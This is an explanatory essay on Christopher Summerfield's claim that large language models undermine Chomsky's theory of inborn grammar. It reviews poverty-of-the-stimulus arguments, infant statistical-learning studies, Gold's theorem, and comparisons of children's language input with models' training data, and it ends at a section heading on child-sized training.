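# Christopher Summerfield on Chomsky, language acquisition and what large language models show about learning

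## Background: inborn grammar, learning from patterns, and Summerfield's book

Children pick up the grammar of their first language without lessons, and linguists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about how. Nativists, most famously the American linguist Noam Chomsky, hold that children are born with knowledge or mechanisms specific to language. Empiricists think children need only general learning abilities and the language they hear. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have reopened the argument because they write grammatical sentences after training on text.

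Christopher Summerfield, who takes the success of these models as evidence against Chomsky, is professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford and used to work at the AI company DeepMind. In January 2024 he became research director of the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, according to his college's announcement, *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (Wadham College, 2024). His book *These Strange New Minds* came out in March 2025. He said in a podcast interview, *How AI Learned to Talk and What It Means* (Metacast, 2025), that he had finished it at the end of 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT.

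### Chomsky's case for an inborn grammar

The modern dispute began with Chomsky's (1959) *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*. Skinner, a behaviourist, had tried to explain speech using stimulus, response and reinforcement (roughly, a reward that makes a response more likely), the same notions he used for rats pressing bars to get food. Chomsky replied that these notions lose their meaning outside the laboratory. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would attribute the response to some subtle property of the painting. But if the viewer had instead said that it clashed with the wallpaper, Skinner would have had to find a different property after the event. Chomsky also denied that children need careful rewarding to learn a language. An immigrant's child may learn the new language from other children in the street, down to the last detail of pronunciation, while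 the parents struggle with it despite motivation and practice.

Chomsky's alternative to Skinner's account was more tentative than its later reputation suggests. He observed that all normal children acquire comparable and very complex grammars in a short time and largely regardless of intelligence, which "suggests that human beings are somehow specially designed to do this". He left open whether the abilities behind this were mostly innate or came from learning or from the maturing of the nervous system. By the 1967 reprint, he wished he had been less hesitant.

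In *Initial States and Steady States*, Chomsky (1980) made the idea more precise. A child starts in an initial state, which is the same for the whole species, and around puberty reaches a steady state, the adult's knowledge of a language. The initial state works like a mathematical function that takes in experience and produces a grammar. Universal grammar is Chomsky's name for the inborn structure that makes this possible. It is not the grammar of any particular language, since the same child would grow up speaking Japanese in Tokyo and English in Leeds. Chomsky saw no reason to expect one general theory of learning to cover language and everything else, just as no single theory above the level of the cell covers the growth of every organ.

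Chomsky and his followers have changed their view of how much universal grammar contains. The philosopher Dupre traces the stages in *Innateness and Language*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject. In the 1960s, they held that children are born with a format for possible rules and a way to rank competing grammars. From about 1980, they proposed fixed principles plus parameters, which are something like switches. A child could learn from a few sentences whether verbs come before their objects, as in English, or after them, as in Japanese. This made learning easy to explain but evolution hard to explain, because the whole range of possible languages now had to be inborn. Since the 1990s, Chomsky's minimalist programme has tried to get by with little more than one operation, Merge, which joins two expressions into a larger one. Anyone trying to refute universal grammar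 therefore has to say which version they mean.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Nativists rely above all on the argument from the poverty of the stimulus: what children hear is too little to explain the grammar that they acquire, so some of it must be inborn. Dupre's version of the argument comes to this:

1. Children come to know some fact about their language.
2. They hear a certain body of speech, in certain situations.
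3. They have general learning abilities, which they also use outside language.
4. Those abilities, applied to that speech, would not get them to the fact.
5. So something inborn must help them (this follows from 1 to 4).
6. The inborn something is specific to language.
7. Therefore children have inborn equipment specific to language.

Step 6 needs a separate argument, because someone can accept steps 1 to 5 without being a nativist in Chomsky's sense.

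The standard example is how English speakers form questions. "The man is tall" becomes "Is the man tall?", and a child who hears many such pairs could conclude that moving "is" to the front makes a question. But that rule is ambiguous when a sentence contains "is" twice, as in "The man who is tall is happy", a slight variant of Chomsky's own sentence.

- If the rule is "front the first 'is'", the result is "Is the man who tall is happy?"
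- If the rule is "front the 'is' that follows the whole subject", the result is "Is the man who is tall happy?"

Only the second is grammatical English. A learner can apply the first rule using only the order of the words, but the second requires treating "the man who is tall" as a single unit, although no pause or other sound marks it off. Rules of grammar operate on phrases and clauses rather than on word positions, a property linguists call structure dependence. Chomsky suggested that a Martian scientist would try the word-order rule first because it is simpler, and would drop it only when it failed, whereas he said children never make that mistake.

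Nativists also argue that children don't hear enough to correct the wrong rule. Both rules give the same result for every simple question. They can differ only when a sentence has an extra auxiliary verb before the main one, either inside the subject or elsewhere. Chomsky thought a person could hear a vast amount of speech without meeting such a sentence. In 2002, Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz found questions such as "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" in transcripts of speech to children. Julie Legate and Charles Yang then searched the same material more fully and estimated that the relevant sentences made up around 0.05% of it, or one sentence in two thousand. They argued that this was few enough for some children to miss them altogether, and yet every child learns the rule. Whether such sentences are too rare depends on how many sentences a child hears and how much a learner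 can get from a few examples.

A better nativist reply does not depend on counting. Lasnik and Lidz (2016), in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, point out that a question like the one about the dolly shows only that the main verb *can* move. The question is also consistent with a child's belief that any auxiliary may move. To give up that belief, the child would apparently have to learn that certain sentences are wrong, and parents rarely correct grammar.

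A child also has to learn more than which strings of words are permitted. In *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (2011), Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, including Chomsky, use the example "Can eagles that fly eat?" This means "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" and cannot mean "Do eagles that are able to fly eat?", although that would be a sensible question. English speakers know which meanings a sentence cannot have, and an account that explains only how they come to produce the right strings leaves this knowledge unexplained.

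Deaf children in households without a sign language get almost no linguistic input, yet they invent gesture systems of their own. Dupre reports that these systems share many structural properties with spoken languages. This is strong evidence that children bring something of their own to learning language, but weaker evidence that what they bring serves only language.

### Learning from patterns

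The opposing tradition goes back to philosophers such as Locke and Hume, who held that all knowledge comes from experience. In the mid-twentieth century, some linguists took a similar approach, working out the structure of unfamiliar languages by charting which sounds and words occurred next to each other. Chomsky thought these methods could not, even in principle, arrive at a human grammar. Summerfield sees the same split in artificial intelligence, between programs that reason by rules and networks that learn from data. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 637* (2026), he argued that large models had vindicated learning from data.

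Psychologists gave the tradition new life in the 1990s under the name of statistical learning, which means picking up structure from how often sounds or words occur together. The founding experiment dealt with a problem that every infant has to solve, namely where one word stops and the next begins. Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words. It does have a statistical trace of them. In "pretty baby", the syllable "ty" follows "pre" quite regularly, because the two belong to one word, whereas "ba" is only one of many syllables that can follow "ty". The measure of this is the transitional probability from one syllable to the next:

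transitional probability of Y after X = (how often X is followed by Y) ÷ (how often X occurs)

Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether infants can use the probability that one syllable follows another to find words. They made up four nonsense words of three syllables each, such as "bidaku", and had a speech synthesiser string them together in random order, in a monotone, without pauses or stress. The infants heard 180 words in two minutes. The only cue to where words began and ended was the probability of each syllable given the one before, which was 1.0 within a word and 0.33 across a boundary.

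The researchers then played single three-syllable items repeatedly and timed how long each infant kept looking towards the sound. In the first experiment, 24 infants listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to the words and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in orders they had never heard. In the second, harder experiment, another 24 infants had to tell words from "part-words", which combined the last syllable of one word with the first two of another and had also occurred in the stream, but less often. They listened for an average of 6.77 seconds to the words and 7.60 seconds to the part-words. Both differences were under a second and statistically modest, but infants of this age tend to attend longer to what is new to them, so the results indicate that they had picked out the words.

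In the same issue of *Science*, Bates and Elman remarked that the three researchers had "proven that babies can learn". They were joking, but most theorists at the time did give learning only a minor part in language. The words in the experiment had also been more frequent than the part-words, so the infants might simply have noticed common sequences. *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, a follow-up from 1998, ruled this out by holding frequency equal, and infants still told words and part-words apart.

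Learning grammar involves much more than finding words, and Dupre regards it as an open question how far statistical learning extends to syntax. In one empiricist proposal, the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello explains the question about the tall man without any rule of movement. He argues that children constantly hear strings like "the man who is tall" and never hear "the man who tall", so they keep the familiar unit whole. This explanation works for the tall man question but not obviously for the one about eagles, because "eagles that fly" is an acceptable string on either reading.

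A more general answer to the lack of correction is that a learner who keeps track of probabilities can treat the absence of a construction as evidence against it. English speakers say "Manish passed Alonzo the suitcase" but not "Manish donated the museum the money", though nobody tells children this. Amy Perfors and colleagues showed in 2010 that a statistical model can learn such exceptions. If "donate" could be used like "pass", an example should have turned up by now, so the lack of one suggests that it can't.

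These researchers all agree that a good deal is inborn, but they disagree about whether any of it exists for language in particular. Tomasello credits children with inborn systems for attention, cooperation, recognising patterns and reading other people's intentions. Aslin and Saffran, who both worked on the infant experiment, argue in *Statistical learning* (2025) that statistical learning cannot work efficiently without biases, whether evolved or learned, because a learner could compute an infinite number of statistics and has to find the few that matter. Nativists accept that experience and general abilities play a role, and Berwick and colleagues want to reduce the part specific to language "ideally to a logical minimum".

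### How a language model learns

An LLM is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. The weights start out random, and so does the output. During training the network receives a stretch of text and assigns each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program looks up the actual next word and computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that word, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The probabilities must add up to one, so giving probability to sequences nobody uses leaves less for those people do use, and absence counts as evidence here too. Publishers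 Weekly's review of *These Strange New Minds* (2024) reports much the same explanation from Summerfield's book, along with his claim that human learning also rests on prediction by trial and error. Developers later train the model further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, to turn it into a usable chatbot. Researchers describe such a model as starting without grammar because no one has written nouns, clauses or a rule for questions into it, and because the usual network design, the transformer, also handles images and sound. It does start with some inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others before it sees the data. The design of the network and the task of predicting the next word both supply some. But no one put those biases there as a theory of human grammar, which is why Summerfield thinks a fluent model is evidence against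 Chomsky.

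## The fluent chatbot as evidence against inborn grammar

Summerfield's argument against Chomsky is mostly a piece of history. As he told it in the Metacast interview, it runs roughly like this:

1. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky challenged linguists to find the rules that generate the valid sentences of a language. Early language programs tried to apply such rules.
2. Other researchers used statistics and neural networks instead, and the lead went back and forth for decades.
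3. By 2015, someone could train a network on the complete works of Shakespeare and get text that looked like Shakespeare but made no sense.
4. LLMs then learned to write fluent and sensible language from very large amounts of text.
5. So language does have rules, but a learner can get them from data.

Summerfield therefore gives Chomsky half the point. Chomsky was right that language has rules and, in his words, "wrong about how they got learned".

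The networks in the Shakespeare example already learned from data, so their failure looked like the limit of the method. Summerfield himself did not believe that fitting a very flexible mathematical function to a lot of text would ever solve the problem. Later models succeeded partly because of their scale and partly because of their design. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi (2024) attributes most of the design's contribution to attention, which lets a transformer use a word from far back in the text to predict the next one. In a story that ChatGPT wrote for him about ants sinking an aircraft carrier, the name "Alex" came back dozens of words after its last use. Older models that used only the preceding few words could not have done that.

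The ant story is also evidence that a model doesn't merely repeat its training text. Piantadosi searched the web for the story's opening words and found no match. Summerfield told Nautilus that LLMs are as good as people or better at the formal side of language, including in entirely new sentences. He limits this claim to English and other languages with plenty of text. Children, however, learn unwritten languages just as well as written ones.

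### Summerfield's words and his reviewers'

Chomsky has as large a part as Alan Turing in *These Strange New Minds*, according to Booklist's *Book Review* (2025). But the publisher's free sample, which runs from the introduction to the start of the third chapter, mentions neither Chomsky nor the poverty of the stimulus, so Summerfield's own words on Chomsky have to come from interviews.

The harshest verdict on Chomsky's theory of language acquisition comes from Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute and author of an introduction to AI, who reviewed Summerfield's book in the TLS (2025). She wrote that the success of LLMs had put "the final nail in the coffin" of the theory. She also called LLMs "a fatal counter-example", because they acquired language from data without any engineered structure specific to language. She does not present either phrase as a quotation from Summerfield.

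Summerfield was milder when the Metacast interviewer asked him whether Chomsky might still be right in some sense. He guessed that the ancient debate between reasoning and learning would prove to be a question of perspective, and he readily agreed that people are born with a predisposition to learn language. But he rejects the idea that calling something inborn explains it, since one can always ask how it came to be inborn.

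### Learning about cats from books

Summerfield had expected text to fall short on meaning as well. He thought a system would need grounding, the connection of words to what people see, hear or do, because nobody could know what a cat is just from reading about cats. He now says he and many others were wrong, and calls the result perhaps the most astonishing scientific discovery of the twenty-first century. In the book's introduction, he recalls that only a few years earlier, most computer scientists thought an AI system could not really know anything about the world without some way to see and hear.

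He explains the surprise with distributional semantics, the theory that a word's meaning can be derived from the words it occurs with. Mitchell gives the example of "bill", which probably means one thing near "bird" and "beak" and another near "plumber" and "cost". The theory places every word in a "semantic space", where its distance from other words defines its meaning.

A toy version with invented numbers shows how this can work. Suppose that in some collection of text "beak" occurs eight times near "bird" and never near "pay", "invoice" occurs six times near "pay" and never near "bird", and "bill" occurs five times near each. Each pair of counts gives a position on a map:

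- beak: (8, 0)
- invoice: (0, 6)
- bill: (5, 5)

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two positions, seen from the point (0, 0). It is 1 when they lie in the same direction and 0 when they lie at right angles. "Beak" and "invoice" score 0, while "bill" scores about 0.71 with each of them, which fits its two meanings. An LLM uses hundreds or thousands of numbers for each word and learns them by predicting text rather than by counting. It also recomputes the position of "bill" in every sentence, so a nearby "plumber" can move it towards "invoice".

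Summerfield does not think this gives a model everything a person has. In a passage Mitchell quotes from the book, Summerfield distinguishes a high road to meaning, learning that "spider" goes with "web", from a low road, seeing a spider in its web. Most people use both, but a model trained only on text has just the high road. He concludes that any thinking it does must be very different from ours.

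All this evidence is about meaning, while universal grammar is a theory about syntax, so a nativist could accept distributional semantics and still hold that children are born with grammar. The evidence also supports empiricism in an odd way, because the empiricists Summerfield describes in his book held that knowledge comes through the senses, and a text-only model has none. Summerfield was more exact later, on unSILOed Podcast, when he said that language in huge volumes contains enough structure to reveal patterns one would expect to learn only by seeing.

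The connection to Chomsky is therefore indirect. Experts had strong intuitions about what nobody could learn from text alone, and those intuitions were wrong about cats. This is a reason to put less trust in the similar intuition that nobody could learn grammar from examples, though it does not show that that intuition is false.

### Could no learner do it, or could no child?

A counter-example refutes a general statement, so Mitchell's phrase raises the question of which general statement nativists made. There are two candidates, and both sides often run them together:

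- No learner without inborn grammar could acquire a grammar from examples.
- No child without inborn grammar could acquire one from what children hear.

One LLM is enough to refute the claim that all learners need inborn grammar, provided that the model really has acquired grammar and that nobody built the grammar in. It does not refute the claim that children need inborn grammar, because an LLM is trained on vastly more language than a child hears.

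Piantadosi tested whether ChatGPT had acquired grammar using Chomsky's standard example, a question formed from a sentence with two auxiliary verbs. He gave it the sentence "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" and asked for a single question about whether the accordion was in the rain. ChatGPT correctly answered "Is the accordion that is being repaired out in the rain?", which moving the first "is" to the front would not have produced.

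This test is easier than it looks, because Piantadosi's instruction revealed what the question was about, and the training text probably contained many of the similar examples that linguists have published for decades. But the evidence that LLMs are fluent hardly depends on the accordion example. Mitchell, who doubts that LLMs deserve to be called minds, considers it indisputable that they generate language at a human level. Fluent output is weaker evidence that a model knows what a sentence *cannot* mean, as English speakers do with the question about eagles that fly.

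Some nativists did come close to saying that no learner could do it. In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense but grammatical, while the same words in reverse order are not even grammatical. He reasoned that neither had ever occurred in English, so a statistical model would treat them alike. In 2000, long before ChatGPT, the computer scientist Fernando Pereira proved him wrong by showing that a statistical model that sorts words into classes gives the grammatical order a far higher probability. When Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for ten more sentences like Chomsky's, it produced "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly" and nine others with much the same structure. He noted that they were mostly odd rather than meaningless.

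There was also a mathematical argument. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that receives sentences of an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each. The learner succeeds if its guess is eventually right and then never changes. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a family that contains all the finite languages (those with a limited number of sentences) and even one infinite language. The proof works by trickery:

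1. Suppose that the learner can identify every finite language.
2. A hostile teacher picks the infinite language and repeats its first few sentences until the learner guesses the finite language that contains only those.
3. The teacher adds another sentence and repeats the enlarged set until the learner settles on the larger finite language.
4. The teacher continues in this way for ever. Every sentence of the infinite language turns up sooner or later, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

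The theorem is correct, but it doesn't follow that children need inborn grammar. Gold's learner has to succeed even with a hostile teacher, which children don't have. The theorem also doesn't specify what kind of bias would solve the learner's problem. Any bias that rules out enough of the family might work, even one unrelated to language. Piantadosi cites a 2007 result by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi, who showed that an idealised learner can find the right grammar among all possible computations from correct sentences alone. Their learner needs unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't explain how children learn, but it does undercut the claim that such learning is impossible.

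Piantadosi recalls that his undergraduate syntax textbook offered a "proof" that parts of syntax must be innate because nobody can learn an infinite, productive system. He says such proofs of impossibility turned out to be wrong. He is right that the textbook's inference fails, but an LLM cannot refute Gold's theorem, and its task is different from Gold's. It estimates probabilities and doesn't have to settle on exactly the right language.

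Most of the nativist case, however, has always been about children. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, as Dupre states it, concerns the speech children hear and their general abilities. When Legate and Yang counted how rarely the critical questions occur in speech to children, they assumed that the amount mattered. The count would have been irrelevant if no learner could ever acquire the rule from examples. Chomsky's account of the child's initial state is a hypothesis about how human minds develop, and a machine that reaches a similar result by another route does not contradict it.

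A fluent LLM refutes some nativists' claim that grammar can't be learned without inborn knowledge of it. That claim made their position look stronger than it was. Their main claim, that children are born with such knowledge, could still be true, but they now have to defend it with evidence about children.

### Refutation, or only a loss of plausibility

Piantadosi goes much further than Summerfield. In the 2023 preprint of his paper, he wrote that LLMs undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". The published abstract has only "strong claims", but the title still includes the word "refute", and he is arguing against Chomsky's whole approach to linguistics. Summerfield accepts that language has rules and disagrees only about how people acquire them, while Piantadosi doubts that rules are the right description at all. LLMs work with continuous quantities and store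 a word's grammar and meaning together, whereas Chomsky had held since the 1950s that grammar is independent of meaning.

He also regards a trained model as a scientific theory of language, and he defends this with an example from physics. Suppose a physicist does not know whether a force weakens in proportion to distance or to distance squared. She can put both possibilities into one formula:

F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

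Here r is the distance and α is a number estimated from measurements. If the best fit puts α close to 1, the force weakens in proportion to distance, and if it puts α close to 0, the force weakens in proportion to distance squared. The physicist has chosen between two theories by fitting a number. Piantadosi thinks that training an LLM does the same thing with billions of numbers and a huge space of possible theories, although the chosen theory is very hard to read.

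The example supports the claim that a trained network embodies a theory of something. But the measurements here are sentences that people have written, so the network embodies a theory of what people write. A theory of how children learn would also have to fit facts about children, such as what they hear, the order in which they master constructions, and which mistakes they make or never make. Piantadosi partly concedes this. He calls the size of the training data probably the most important limitation of the models as accounts of acquisition, and says it will be important to test them on human-sized datasets. He predicts that they will succeed with small changes to their design, but that prediction does not yet refute the case for inborn grammar.

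The linguist Jordan Kodner and co-authors replied to Piantadosi that LLMs explain human language about as well as aeroplanes explain how birds fly. Piattelli-Palmarini and co-authors, including Chomsky, make a similar complaint. They recognise the networks as engineering achievements but call them poor models of mind and brain, because developers train them on text alone, while a child's language develops together with its body and experience.

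The aeroplane comparison is fair, but it supports both sides. An aeroplane refutes the claim that nothing can fly without flapping its wings, but it doesn't show whether birds flap theirs. Similarly, according to Quanta Magazine (2025), working language models prove that "something resembling language learning" can happen without the machinery Chomsky proposed, though Kodner and his co-authors would stress the word "resembling".

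It also doesn't follow that linguists can ignore the models. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) describes the same dismissal in terms of submarines and fish, and rejects it. It also rejects the idea that the models make linguistic theory unnecessary. One practical reason to keep the models is that researchers can change what a model reads and train it again, which they aren't allowed to do with a baby. Isabel Papadimitriou, a computational linguist at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that language has no animal model, and that language models are the first thing researchers can experiment on by intervening.

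In 2025 the linguist Stefan Müller took a position between Piantadosi and his critics. He thinks Chomsky's claims about innateness had well-known flaws long before LLMs, and that the models do not refute those claims because they differ from human brains in too many ways. But he accepts that the models' success makes the claims less plausible. This seems the most defensible reading of the evidence from fluency, though how far anyone should shift depends on why they believed in inborn grammar. Some believed in it because they could not imagine any other way to learn a language, and LLMs have removed that reason. But people who believed in it because children hear so little language can reply that LLMs are trained on far more.

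## How a child's experience compares with a model's training data

Children learn to talk from far less language than an LLM is trained on. In the Metacast interview, Summerfield recalled an analogy he thought was in his book, that ChatGPT's training exposed it to as much language as a person would hear if they had been learning continuously since the middle of the last ice age. He then called this a false analogy. The arithmetic is correct, but he objects to comparing the two quantities at all.

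### The ice-age sum

How many words children hear depends a lot on the household. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, draw on two sets of estimates that together range from about 2 million to 11 million words a year. Frank (2023), a Stanford psychologist, uses slightly wider bounds in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, equivalent to 1.2 million to 12 million words a year.

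Newer recordings fit these estimates. For *The Richness of Experience* (2026), Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes for up to the first 1,000 days of a child's life. They have analysed eight homes so far, with a median of 960 days of recording. The transcripts of speech near each child contain roughly 6 to 27 million words. A child who heard 27 million words in 960 days would hear about 10 million a year.

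OpenAI has not published the amount of text used to train ChatGPT, but Warstadt and Bowman estimate that its predecessor GPT-3, from 2020, was trained on about 200 billion words. A child would need about 18,000 years to hear that many at 11 million words a year, or 100,000 years at 2 million. The last ice age ran from roughly 115,000 to 12,000 years ago, so its middle, about 60,000 years ago, falls within that range. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025) gives 92,000 years for ChatGPT, which is also within the range, but doesn't show the calculation.

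Some models had already outgrown the comparison when Summerfield finished his book in 2023. Frank mentions a leak that year about a model trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks that a model reads. Two years later, Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for its model Qwen3. A token of English is about three quarters of a word on average, so the sum for Qwen3 is:

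1. 36 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 27 trillion words.
2. 27 trillion ÷ 11 million words a year ≈ 2.5 million years.
3. 27 trillion ÷ 2 million words a year = 13.5 million years.

Even the lower result is about eight times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Frank estimates that a five-year-old has encountered between 6 million and 60 million words, so Qwen3 had at least 450,000 times as much language as a child who already speaks in full sentences.

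This overstates how much text a model needs to learn grammar. Qwen3's training data cover more than a hundred languages as well as computer code, and developers add text largely to give models more knowledge and abilities. A fairer question would be how little text is enough for grammar, which researchers can test by training models on roughly as many words as a child hears.

### Why Summerfield rejects his own comparison

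Summerfield objects that a child and a model begin learning with different inheritances. He calls a model's training "Lamarckian", after the naturalist Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives, because each round of training builds on what the model learned in the previous one. Children are Darwinian: they inherit none of their parents' memories, but natural selection has predisposed them to learn language, though not any particular one.

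He likens this to meta-learning, an AI technique that trains a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. Evolution would be the long outer process and childhood the quick inner one. Anyone comparing how much data people and machines need should therefore say whether they mean a person's development or the evolution of the species. Summerfield thinks neither properly matches a training run.

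The Lamarckian label works only if each round of training counts as a generation. If the whole run counts as one life, keeping what earlier rounds taught is memory, which children have too. But Summerfield's main point doesn't depend on the label. A model starts with random weights, so its training has to provide both what a child learns from listening and whatever a child already has at birth. Comparing that training with a childhood leaves out evolution's contribution, but comparing it with evolution doesn't work either, because our ancestors had no language for most of evolutionary history and children don't inherit sentences.

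This reply weakens a popular argument for nativism, that children must have inborn grammar because they need so much less data than LLMs. Some of a model's data may make up for general abilities that evolution gave children, such as memory and attention. But the reply weakens LLMs as evidence for empiricism just as much. If nobody can compare a training run with a childhood, a model's success doesn't show that a child could learn language without inborn grammar.

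Warstadt and Bowman explain that if a model learns a rule without inborn grammar, and has no advantage over a child, then a child could learn the rule without inborn grammar too. But if the model has a large advantage, such as the vast amounts of text used to train today's chatbots, that advantage may explain its success.

### What Summerfield grants Chomsky

In the same interview, Summerfield agreed with Chomsky that people are born with priors, or inductive biases, which Summerfield attributes to earlier cycles of evolution. As evidence, he compares humans with other apes. Chimpanzees and gorillas are highly intelligent, have complicated social and political lives, and can learn to communicate, but they can't learn to do so in what he calls "infinitely expressive sentences" that follow rules of syntax. He concludes that there was something special about human evolution.

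In her TLS review, Mitchell describes universal grammar as an innate mental structure "predisposed to learn syntax". Summerfield concedes that people are born with a predisposition to learn language, which is hard to tell apart from universal grammar on Mitchell's loose definition. But he clearly rejects Chomsky's further claim, as she reports it, that language cannot be acquired without such a structure.

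On the stricter definition, what is inborn has to be specific to language, and the evidence from apes can't settle whether it is. Apes can't learn algebra either, and nobody concludes that people are born with a special faculty for algebra. Humans might differ from apes in memory, imitation or willingness to cooperate, any of which would help with language and much else. Summerfield doesn't say which kind of predisposition he means. His other remarks suggest a general one, since he thinks training a large network can produce the computations needed for reasoning as well as for language. If so, he has conceded only what empiricists such as Tomasello already accept.

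Summerfield objects to the word "inborn", in which he sees "always a sleight of hand", and his objection applies to Merge too. If there is a gene for Merge, he wants to know where it came from and what evolutionary pressure produced it. The question is fair, and hard to answer under older versions of universal grammar, which attributed a great deal to genes. But it isn't evidence that nothing is inborn. People knew that birds hatch with wings long before anyone could explain how wings evolved. The same question applies to the predisposition that Summerfield himself proposes.

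Warstadt and Bowman suggest that a child born knowing some piece of grammar would have a head start over one who had to learn it. Evolution might therefore favour inborn knowledge even when it isn't strictly needed. So even a perfect demonstration that grammar is learnable wouldn't prove that children learn all of it.

### Training as evolution

The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro take the comparison with evolution much further than Summerfield does. In *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), they describe training an LLM as a kind of Darwinian evolution. The population is the vast set of possible settings for the model's weights, each small adjustment is a mutation, and settings that predict text badly die out. They say that LLMs use thousands of years of human time, and give a figure of 2,855 years for GPT-3. This is far below the ice-age estimate because it assumes someone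 reading day and night rather than a child listening. They got the figure by asking ChatGPT, but it is about right for 300 billion words at 200 words a minute.

They accuse Piantadosi and others of confusing learning, evolution and maturation. Learning depends wholly on outside experience, while evolution works by variation and selection over generations. Chomsky's followers think language matures in a child. In their view, experience triggers its growth but mostly doesn't determine its content, just as an organ needs food to grow but the food doesn't determine its shape. They argue that if a model's training corresponds to evolution, it can't show whether children learn their language or mature into it.

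Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's Darwinian comparison describes training less convincingly than Summerfield's does. Darwinian mutations occur whether or not they help, whereas the training program calculates which change to each weight would reduce the error and makes it. Training also usually changes a single model, rather than a population whose weaker members die. Because useful changes are directed and then kept, the process looks more like Lamarckian evolution. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro acknowledge that "survival" and "death" are their own metaphors.

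Their conclusion about children doesn't depend on the biology. A process that starts from random weights and uses trillions of words could reach the same grammar as a child by a completely different route. They compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve similar traits. But "nothing" is still too strong, because a fluent model does count against the claim that no learner could get grammar from examples, whatever its training is called.

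They also deny that LLMs start as blank slates. A network's design, tokens and training task give it biases, which they call a "digital genome" and a form of implicit nativism. Most of these biases are not specific to language. To use the transformer as evidence for their view, nativists would have to show that its biases favour grammar in particular.

### Speech, sight and conversation

A text-only model has only Summerfield's high road to meaning, while most children also have the low road of perception, which gives them information that the word counts leave out. According to the Max Planck Institute's account of work by the psychologist Caroline Rowland, children also seek out such information. They crawl towards new toys, handle them and point at what interests them, which creates new chances to learn.

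There is little evidence that sight and touch make up for the trillions of words that models are trained on and children never hear. Warstadt and Bowman found hardly any results up to 2022 in which adding images made a network better at language. They suspected that the models or their data might explain this, because many had learned from picture captions, which are nothing like conversation.

Speech and text have different advantages. Speech has intonation, which may help a child work out which words belong together, while text has spaces and punctuation, and much of it has been edited. Home recordings are so noisy that Raviv and colleagues instead trained their model on a synthetic voice reading the transcripts.

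Many children also hear simplified speech about whatever is in front of them. In *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, the computer scientist Fyshe (2025) says that raising a baby like an LLM would mean sitting it in front of a web browser showing random pages all day. Simplified speech can't be essential, though, because adults in some communities hardly ever speak to young children this way, and those children still learn to talk.

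### Which words come first, and how fast

Babies and models also learn words in a different order. Researchers ask parents which words their child knows and define a word's age of acquisition as the age at which half of children know it. Fyshe reports that English-learning babies tend to start with words that matter in their own lives, such as "mommy", "hi" and "yum yum". A team led by Tyler Chang applied a similar threshold to language models in 2022 and found that the models learn the most frequent words first, including "on", "you" and "his". Babies learn function words like "on", which have a grammatical role, much later, even though these words are very common.

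This is good evidence that models don't follow the same path as a child learning language. It does little to support the idea of inborn grammar, because a baby's interest in its mother and its food explains well enough why it says "mommy" and "yum yum".

Children also speed up. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), Frank treats each word as a bucket that fills a little whenever the child hears it. Once the bucket is full, the child knows the word. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age like this:

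odds ∝ age^κ

If κ (kappa) is 1, every hearing of a word counts equally, so a child who is twice as old and has heard twice as much has twice the odds of saying it. Frank fitted the model to parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese and got values of κ between 10.6 and 13.3. With κ at 11, doubling the age multiplies the odds by 2^11, or about 2,000. A word with odds of one to a thousand at twelve months would have odds of about two to one at twenty-four months. Toddlers may hear "book" thousands of times before they say it, while a preschooler can learn "ibex" from one trip to the zoo.

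Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. He measured how quickly the models got better at predicting each word, and κ was around 1, meaning that they kept learning but did not get better at learning. The two measures are not identical, and parents' reports of what children *say* also reflect how well a child can talk, but it is hard to attribute a gap between 1 and 11 to these differences alone.

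Frank suggests two causes: children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and they use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. Both would help a child learn more from less speech without requiring an inborn grammar. But his data are about vocabulary, not the rules of grammar that provide the nativists' best examples.

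## What linguists reply, and what the experiments found

No linguist appears to have answered Summerfield by name. Many have replied to other people who make the same argument, that networks learned language without an inborn grammar, so children could too. Experiments can test two of these replies. Some linguists say that models succeed only because they train on enormous amounts of text, so researchers have trained models on roughly as many words as a child hears. Others say that a network can learn any language, even one no human could, so its success with English is no evidence about how children learn. To test this, researchers have trained models on languages with rules unlike those of any human language.

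### Training on as many words as a child hears

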